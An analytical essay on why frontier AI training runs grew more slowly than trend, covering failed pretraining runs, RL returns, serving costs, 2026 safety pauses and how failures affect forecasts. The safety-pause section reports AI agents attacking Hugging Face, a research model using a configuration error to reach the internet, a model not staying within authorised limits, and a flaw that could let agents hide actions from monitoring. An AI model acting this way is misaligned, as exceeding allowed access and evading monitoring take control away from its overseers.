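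Extending runs also can't make up the difference for much longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else replaced that growth, fivefold growth would fall to about threefold.

### More capability per dollar from RL

Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5 is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI illustrates this for GPT-4.5 with figures of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI argues that new methods for training reasoning models made the extra post-training at least as useful as the extra pretraining.

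Epoch AI also estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In the illustration, a $22 million model could then replace one costing $202 million. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten is rough, comes from limited data and depends on the benchmark. But the saving would still be large if the true factor were three.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model. Epoch AI gives several reasons why OpenAI probably couldn't have done so in time. Post-training experiments on a large model are slower and more expensive, as Google reportedly found later with Gemini 3.5 Pro. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality training tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023.

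This explanation fits OpenAI's spending better than a general lack of compute does. Epoch AI estimates, from figures reported by The Information, that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The company nearly doubled this spending while making its flagship run smaller, so it must have preferred to use the extra money elsewhere, probably much of it on experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that a developer needs to be sure its algorithms are right before betting on a large run.

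However, Epoch AI infers OpenAI's reasons from outside the company, and the same numbers could also mean that a large run went badly. OpenAI would have moved its money into smaller models and experiments in that case too. The two explanations could both be partly true, because disappointing pretraining runs make RL look better by comparison.

The advantage of RL was also bound to shrink. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase RL compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, similarly wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published a figure that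 would confirm this.

### The cost of serving a large model

A bigger model costs more to run every time someone uses it. In late 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Understanding AI. These prices are only a rough guide to costs because they include a profit margin. Few customers will pay five times as much for a slightly better answer.

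For a company with OpenAI's audience, these costs can easily exceed the cost of the training run. About half of its compute went to serving users in 2025. At the end of the year that would have been the equivalent of roughly 870,000 H100s. If OpenAI had moved all of that traffic to a model with twice as many active parameters, it would have needed another 870,000, more than three times as many chips as the 10^27 FLOP run discussed above, and it would have needed them permanently. (A company can avoid much of this by sending only the hardest questions to its largest model.)

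Serving costs give a developer a reason not to sell a large model, but the developer may still have reason to train one and distill it into a smaller model. Epoch AI says it is unclear how much these costs influenced the size of GPT-5, because OpenAI could have done this. SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic did something similar with Claude 3.5 Opus, though Amodei has denied at least part of this.

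If other developers have trained large models only as teachers, the public record understates how fast runs grew.

### The safety pauses of 2026

Since August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they slowed their training for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. The company wrote, "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. For two weeks, it stopped RL training on models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned RL run on hold, and later said that it had started that run on 28 August.

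The second pause followed a September incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported during the pause that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A shelved model brings in no revenue, even though the compute to train it has already been used.

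In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The start of pretraining moved from November to January, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He would delay it further if necessary.

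The last column shows the share by which each delay would reduce the size of a developer's largest run at any given date. This assumes that the delay moved the developer's whole schedule back and that its runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year.

| Developer | What stopped | Length | Reduction in run size at a given date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL on models intended for deployment | 2 weeks | 6% |
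| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | 5% |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining | at least 6 weeks | at least 17% |

The safety pauses have slowed the training runs of 2026 and 2027, but so far only slightly. They can't explain why GPT-5's compute was about 17 months behind the trend in the earlier table, because they came a year after its release. The delay matters more for which company is ahead than for how fast compute grows. When Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", he was comparing it with the few months that separate the leading American companies.

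Some safety measures continue to slow development after the pauses end. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Since RL consists largely of inference, a fixed number of chips could generate up to a sixth fewer attempts. When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others. It also plans to wait 14 days before using any new model that "advances the frontier" to research how to make later models more capable.

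Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't check whether safety was the real reason for the delay, because nobody else saw the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of "more than a month" before the company listed its shares and before Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a late data centre or an unsolved bug could delay a run by the same six weeks, and a company would rather attribute the delay to caution.

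OpenAI's reasons have somewhat better outside support. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reported several new weaknesses in its internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The security problem was therefore real, but that doesn't show how long a pause it required. For Anthropic, the best outside confirmation may come from the independent evaluators that, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), have begun working inside the company. They could confirm the original schedule if Anthropic let them publish it.

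### The large models that worked

Gemini 3, Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra are evidence that large pretraining runs still produce good models, but very little is known about how large the runs behind them were.

When Gemini 3 came out, Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, credited its gains to improvements in both pretraining and post-training and said he saw no sign of a limit. Google hasn't disclosed the model's compute, so the pretraining gains could have come from more compute, better data or better training methods. Meta delayed Avocado after it failed to match Gemini 3. Google's success during OpenAI's supposed drought gives some support to SemiAnalysis's view that OpenAI had a problem of its own. But Google also designs its own chips and had a large supply of them, so the difference between the companies could be due to skill, hardware or both.

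Fortune reported in March 2026 that a leaked draft announcement described Claude Mythos as larger than Anthropic's Opus models. That description doesn't show how much compute the training run used, because it doesn't include the number of tokens. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If he is right about the lead, a larger model was well worth training. The delay also shows that a release date can be a poor guide to when a run succeeded.

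OpenAI has said even less about the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra. Its statements from August concern RL, monitoring and security. The model was clearly not a failure, since its cyber capabilities were strong enough to change how the company ran its research. But those capabilities could have come from a bigger base model, much more RL or both.

All three models went through extensive post-training. Separating its effect from that of pretraining would require the base models' losses and test scores, or the same RL applied to an older base model, and no developer has published either. The three successes therefore show that large developers could still build much better models in 2025 and 2026, but they are only weak evidence that more pretraining compute was the reason.

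### What would separate the explanations

The evidence suggests that OpenAI most likely chose a smaller model for GPT-5 because of the higher returns to RL and pressure to release something soon. There were too few chips for a 10^27 FLOP run at the time, and the disappointing GPT-4.5 probably made the smaller model an easier choice. No one outside the companies can say whether training runs in 2026 fell behind the trend, because the compute used for the main models is not publicly known.

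Internal records could distinguish the explanations fairly easily.

| If this held back growth | Company records would show |
|---|---|
| Failed runs | Large runs started and abandoned, or finished with a loss well above the forecast |
| Too few chips | Large runs planned and postponed until a new site opened |
| Better returns to RL and experiments | Chips available, but smaller gains expected from pretraining than from other uses |
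| Serving costs | Large models trained successfully, then used only internally or as teachers |
| Safety | Chips and recipe ready, with a dated decision to wait |

Some of these records may become public. Denain and Wu found stock market filings to be their best source on how developers divide their compute, and they hoped for more filings from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic. But a prospectus that reports total spending would not reveal an abandoned run unless it also stated how many large runs the company had started.

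The timing of the next increase will also help test these explanations. If pretraining stopped growing mainly because returns to RL were high, it should already have started growing again, because RL compute has had time to catch up. If the main limit is the size of individual sites, the largest increase should come when bigger data centres open in late 2027 and 2028. If runs stay near 5 × 10^26 FLOP even then, and there has been no long safety pause, failed runs or poor returns to pretraining would become much more likely explanations.

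## What failed runs imply for forecasts of AI progress

Most forecasters of AI progress extend a past trend, such as the growth of training compute or test scores, and people disagree about whether to correct these forecasts for failed runs. Some take failures as evidence that scaling has stopped working. Others expect failures to slow progress more as runs get bigger, or think developers can recover the compute that failures waste. The forecasts may also need no correction, because developers had failed runs in the past too and the trend already includes them.

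### Evidence against scaling, or against two companies?

In March 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the latest efforts of Meta and xAI as colossally expensive failed experiments in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*. Meta's new model was good but not what Mark Zuckerberg had hoped for, and Elon Musk had conceded that xAI was "not built right first time around". Marcus took both as evidence against "pure scaling", the belief that more compute and data are enough to reach human-level AI. He urged researchers to work on world models and on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

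Later test scores provide a way to check forecasts of AI progress. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Released | Score | Best score at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.6 | 11.6 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 158.6 | 6.0 |
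| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 147.5 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 162.5 | 8.6 |

Meta roughly halved its gap to the leader with the model it released a few weeks after Marcus wrote. Marcus's case is stronger for xAI, which fell from nearly level with the leader to about seven months behind. But if returns to scale were collapsing for everyone, the leaders should have slowed too. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from September 2024 to the release of GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from then to June 2026. This suggests xAI had a problem of its own, which is also the natural reading of Musk's remark.

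Marcus has more support for the narrow claim that extra compute and data aren't enough by themselves. Epoch AI finds that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 less than seven weeks later. Even so, progress without reasoning training wasn't fading. The best such score rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then by 10 points in the eleven months to GPT-4.5. (The uncertainty on each score is several points, so the exact rates mean little.)

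Unreleased models are even harder to interpret. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor accepted the reports of late 2024 that several laboratories had done larger runs without releasing the results. They pointed out that training might have failed to converge, engineers might have struggled to keep a run going across several data centres, the model might have improved too little to release, or it might still have been in fine-tuning. Some of these problems are temporary, so they thought it premature to declare the end of scaling. They also doubted that insiders could settle the matter, because knowing about unreleased models puts a company only a few months ahead, which matters little in a three-year forecast. Company leaders also have a commercial interest in what they predict. The best score has risen by about 20 points since December 2024, which supports the authors'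 caution.

One disappointing run is weak evidence that returns to scale have collapsed, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that they have. If they have, 90% of large runs will disappoint. If they haven't, 40% will still disappoint because of bugs, poor data or bad timing. One disappointing run raises the forecaster's estimate to 36%, and a second raises it to 56%. But a success is six times as likely if returns haven't collapsed, so a single success after that lowers the estimate to 17%. If ordinary failures affected only 5% of runs, the first disappointment would have raised the estimate to 82%. Marcus's two examples would be strong evidence only if large runs rarely failed for ordinary reasons, and the engineers' accounts suggest that they often do.

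### How much delay failures cause

Failures can slow progress even if scaling works. Consider a deliberately simple, illustrative model in which a developer plans a run five times larger each year. Each attempt fails with probability p, and each failure costs six months. That is a reasonable length for a failed pretraining run, because GPT-4.5's took roughly three to five and a half months and engineers also need time to find the fault. On average, the developer has p/(1 − p) failures before each success, so a fivefold step takes this many years:

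T = 1 + 0.5 × p/(1 − p)

Training compute then grows by a factor of 5^(1/T) a year. At p = 0.3, T is 1.21 and the factor is about 3.8.

The largest successful run in the industry grows faster than this, because only one developer has to succeed at each step. If four developers each fail independently 30% of the time, all four fail 0.8% of the time (0.3^4). The last two columns below are for the case where all four attempt each step at the same time and one success lets everyone move on to the next step.

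| Chance that an attempt fails | One developer | Best of four, independent failures | Best of four, a third of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6× a year | 5.0× | 4.9× |
| 30% | 3.8× | 5.0× | 4.6× |
| 50% | 2.9× | 4.7× | 4.2× |

Shared causes of failure remove much of this protection. If a third of each developer's failures come from a cause that affects all four at once, the chance that all four fail rises from 0.8% to 10% at p = 0.3. Developers are exposed to such causes because they buy many of the same chips, use some of the same open-source libraries and train on much of the same web text. They can also share a wrong belief, as they did when they followed the Kaplan law.

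One of the four developers, OpenAI, set 10 of the 13 records on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026. When it released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best model in the table from any other company was 5.8 points behind, a gap of about five months at the current pace. A failed run at the leading company can therefore hold back the frontier for a while, even if its rivals' runs all go well.

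However, the model exaggerates the delay because it assumes developers take every step in order. Chips keep arriving while engineers look for a bug. A developer that restarts six months late could use a cluster 2.2 times as large as it first planned and return to its original schedule in one run. Failures would then cause gaps between good models without lowering the long-run growth of compute. The lower growth rates in the table apply only if a developer has to master each size before attempting the next, or if failures make investors less willing to pay for more chips.

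A run that finishes but wastes a share w of its compute also has a cost in time:

months lost = 12 × ln(1/(1 − w)) / ln 5

When compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles in about five months, so losing half the compute sets progress back by about that long. A flaw that raises reducible loss by 5% wastes 27% of the compute, which is a delay of a little over two months, and wasting 90% is a delay of 17 months. The delays are shorter if better methods are also raising effective compute. If software also improves threefold each year, losing half the compute sets progress back by only about three months.

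### Whether new faults run out

The delay will grow over time only if failures become more frequent or more expensive. Dwarkesh Patel's podcast notes compare the question to an argument about ageing. Some people think old age kills in about five ways, such as heart disease and cancer, so curing those five would nearly solve the problem. Patel's source doubted that failed runs have so few causes and expected new ones at each new scale.

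That could be true without the delay growing. Many faults do no harm below some threshold, like the FP16 sum that goes wrong only after about 2,000 equal contributions. If such thresholds are spread evenly over future scale-ups, each fivefold increase exposes about the same number of new faults. The chance of failure and the average delay per scale-up then stay constant.

For illustration, let n be the number of new serious faults at each step and d the share that engineers catch before they ruin the run. If the faults are independent, the chance of failure is approximately:

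p = 1 − e^(−n(1 − d))

If a run has five new faults (n) and the team has a 93% chance of catching each one (d), the chance that at least one goes uncaught (p) is about 30%. With ten new faults, it rises to about 50%. Patel's source gave a good reason to think that new faults won't disappear, but the delay will grow only if the number of new faults rises or the chance of catching each one falls.

The public record suggests that developers solve old faults. Meta had to rewind OPT-175B after its loss diverged in 2022, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI later reported much larger runs without a rollback. But OpenAI, working at the frontier, still ran into the torch.sum bug while training GPT-4.5, despite its experience with GPT-4. New methods also introduce faults, so new ones could keep appearing even if runs stopped growing. For example, the mismatch between sampler and trainer became a serious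 problem only when developers began to rely on reinforcement learning.

Some faults that grow with scale are predictable, so they are much less likely to make a forecast wrong. More chips mean more hardware failures, and a run stops making progress if saving and reloading checkpoints takes longer than the time between failures. panilya's *Could GPU hardware failures limit AI training scaling?* summarises an estimate that clusters could reach about 4 million GPUs before this happened, even with models growing at the usual pace, which is more than developers were planning to build. Saving a checkpoint of about 5 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B took only 2.5 seconds. Developers can plan for hardware failures years ahead, which they can't do for a bug in a summation function.

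### Compute that developers could recover

Goedecke draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same stories. He argues that the efficiency of complex software usually depends less on brilliant ideas than on the number of "boneheaded mistakes" in it. He suspects that nobody, even inside a laboratory, knows what share of a run's compute is lost to bugs. If that share is large, developers can improve their models by fixing mistakes, without waiting for more chips.

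If fixes reduce the waste in a typical run from 50% to 10%, useful compute rises by a factor of 1.8, equal to a little over four months of growth at fivefold a year. Spread over three years, the improvement would raise annual growth in useful compute from fivefold to about 6.1-fold. Growth would then return to fivefold, because the gain from removing that waste happens only once. New bugs can create more waste to remove, but waste that stays at a constant level doesn't add to growth.

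Goedecke also mentions silly bugs that make training a hundred times worse. Fixing one would help as much as nearly three years of growth in compute. But by the Chinchilla formula, losing 99% of the compute roughly doubles the reducible loss, and engineers would notice that when they compared the run with their smaller ones. Very large gains are more likely to come from fixing a mistake that affects every run in the comparison, as the error in the Kaplan law did.

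He describes AI development as a series of lightning strikes, in which a bug or a clever idea suddenly makes an enormous difference. The capability index shows something like this for single companies. Meta, for example, gained almost 20 points in the year between Maverick and Muse Spark. The best score across all companies rises much more smoothly. Each of the 11 records set after o1, up to June 2026, beat the previous one by at most 3.2 points. With several developers competing, one company's sudden fix often only brings it level with the others, so the best score hardly changes.

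### Trends that already include failures

A forecaster who extends the industry's past trend and then subtracts something for failed runs counts the failures twice, because the data already include them. Developers lost runs, dealt with bugs and chose poor recipes throughout the years in which compute and test scores grew quickly. If they always wasted half their compute, the trend line would be five months later than it would be without any waste, but its slope would be the same.

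Forecasts need correcting if the failure rate changes. Suppose total compute grows fivefold a year, but the share wasted rises from 10% to 50% over three years. Useful compute then grows only about 4.1-fold a year. The public evidence doesn't show whether waste has been rising or falling, which is a reason to widen the forecast's range but not to shift it up or down.

This argument also depends on the trend being robust. One of the most closely watched trends is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the talk *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, METR researcher Becker (2025) treats straight lines on logarithmic charts as sensible defaults because they have persisted through large changes in scale. Becker also allows that slower growth in compute could flatten the line,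 and that an invention like the transformer could make it steeper.

With two colleagues, he has also worked out what slower growth in compute would do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. They also assume that algorithms improve with the compute spent on experiments. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive a simple rule:

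growth of horizon = constant × growth of R&D compute

If compute growth halves, so does growth in the horizon, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. The constant relating the two growth rates is estimated from OpenAI's total R&D compute, which includes its experiments and presumably any runs it abandoned. Past failures therefore already lower the constant, so the forecast needs no separate allowance for them.

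In the model, if the failure rate jumped from zero to 30% everywhere and no rival could take the step instead, training compute would grow 3.8-fold instead of fivefold. But an abandoned run still uses R&D compute and can teach engineers something, so it can reasonably count as an experiment. If algorithms therefore kept improving 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the horizon would grow about 10% more slowly. If it had been doubling every four months, a hundredfold increase would take about 29 months instead of 27.

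Whitfill and colleagues also found that in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the estimated horizon rose with training compute but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the smaller models had far more data per parameter than the largest one. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this with the Chinchilla formula, a straight line fitted better, explaining 95% of the variation instead of 91%. At least part of the apparent diminishing returns to scaling therefore came from the changing balance between data and parameters. They don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families.

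### What published forecasts assume

The best-known detailed forecast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), also starts from METR's horizons and estimates when AI will reach milestones such as taking over all of a developer's coding. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in inputs, for AI that speeds up research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Its reasons for slower growth include limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy, but not failed runs.

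The model's developers partly correct for such omissions by using their own judgement to adjust its dates. Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his dates a year later. Either adjustment is large enough to cover a six-month delay from a failed run, but not a permanent fall in the growth of compute, because the effect of slower growth accumulates.

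Failed runs affect Epoch AI's projections mostly through their effect on spending. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the largest run will grow 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when it will use a cluster that costs $200 billion. In its conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction, but disappointing progress stops them from attempting larger runs, and the biggest cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion. That scenario reduces the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 from 235 to 61. The counts cover only models that developers have made public, so a run that fails in secret lowers the projection only if it has affected the public record or changes what investors will fund.

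Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concludes that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade, if developers are willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. That is 400 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. In the delay model, a developer that started from Grok 4 in July 2025 would reach this scale in early 2029 without failures, around the start of 2030 with a 30% failure rate, and in early 2031 with a 50% rate. Failures could therefore determine whether a company reaches the feasible limit this decade, though a competitor might get there first.

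People who think pretraining has stalled argue for a larger correction. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that if the success of pretraining made someone expect human-level AI soon, its failure should make them expect it later. The essay cites the reception of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It allows that better algorithms, longer reasoning and the progress already made should keep the forecast from returning fully to what it was before scaling took off.

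The symmetry is sound, but GPT-4.5 was a small test. One reply to the essay estimates that GPT-4.5 had only about three times the compute of some of the models people compared it with, and that the systems of 2028 to 2030 could provide 120 to 250 times as much as GPT-4.5 had. Disappointing results from a threefold increase are weak evidence about what a 120-fold increase would do. Another reply points out that pretraining only has to scale until it produces a base model that, with reinforcement learning, can automate AI research. The essayist partly accepted this second point.

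The longest delays in forecasts come more from limits on money and data than from failed runs. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that developers can't keep raising their spending at the current pace beyond about 2029 without an enormous commercial success, and that natural text will run out around the same time. Repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028. This delays their forecast for a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80% reliability. A few failed runs would cause a much shorter delay, unless they persuaded investors to stop.

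### Progress since GPT-4.5

Forecasts of slower progress based on GPT-4.5 have been wrong so far. From September 2024 to June 2026, the longest gap between record scores on the capability index was about three and a half months, between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.5 came out during that gap. By June 2026, the best score was almost 25 points above GPT-4.5's, a larger increase than the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo's best score to GPT-4.5's.

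Progress had sped up before GPT-4.5 appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. The trend since GPT-4.5 therefore shows that developers found another way to improve their models when a large pretraining run disappointed them, but it doesn't prove that pretraining was working well. Kokotajlo expected progress to slow once reinforcement learning took up most of the compute, and in December 2025 he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The index showed no sign of one in the first half of 2026, but the period he gave has more than a year left.

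METR's horizons are becoming less useful for this check. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. Longer tasks are difficult to build and validate, and Becker expected the problem to get worse over the next two or three years. Kokotajlo feared that METR would nearly give up measuring horizons by 2027, and that nobody could then tell steady growth from a sudden acceleration. A slowdown caused by failed runs could also go unnoticed.

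Even an entire cancelled model can leave little trace in a company's public releases. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, not because its training had failed, and had a successor on sale by November 2026. In OpenAI's own results, reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A forecaster who looked only at public releases would have seen two good models about two months apart.

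### Better bug-finding and fewer runs

AI systems that were good at finding bugs would change the failure rate, so past trends would no longer allow for it correctly. In the fault model above, raising the share of faults caught before they do damage from 93% to 97% cuts the chance of failure from 30% to 14%. One developer's compute then grows 4.4-fold a year instead of 3.8-fold. Faster repairs would help about as much. If a failure cost two months instead of six, growth at the original 30% failure rate would be 4.5-fold. Perfect bug-finding would bring it back to fivefold but no higher, because the number of chips would still limit the size of a run. (AI could also invent better algorithms, which might matter far more, but that isn't a matter of avoiding failures.)

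OpenAI thinks GPT-6.2 Astra could speed up AI development considerably. It is the first public model that the company has rated "High" for self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The rating covers AI research in general and doesn't show that the model can find a silent bug in a large run. Some bugs appear only at full scale, so even an excellent AI engineer would have to wait for the expensive run to reveal them. AI-written training code might also add new bugs.

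As runs grow, however, they leave fewer chances to learn. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach its nine-month economic limit around 2027. If a failure sets a developer back nine months instead of six, a 30% failure rate reduces that developer's growth to about 3.4-fold a year. A company that does one nine-month run at a time also has barely more than one full-size attempt a year to learn from.

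Instead of one large run, a company could make three runs a third of the size. At a 30% failure rate, at least one of them would succeed 97% of the time, but the resulting model would be about eight months behind in compute. If each failure causes a six-month delay, a single large run would be delayed by less than three months on average at the same failure rate. In this simple comparison, splitting the compute is better only if large runs fail nearly 60% of the time. Companies therefore have good reason to concentrate their chips on one run, even though their progress is less regular and they learn less about what goes wrong.

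To estimate a 30% failure rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points, forecasters would need the results of about 21 independent runs. A typical year has produced about three notable models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, so collecting 21 results at that rate would take about seven years. Epoch AI's median projection is 11 such models in 2030. At that rate it would take about two years, but only if companies also reported their failed runs.
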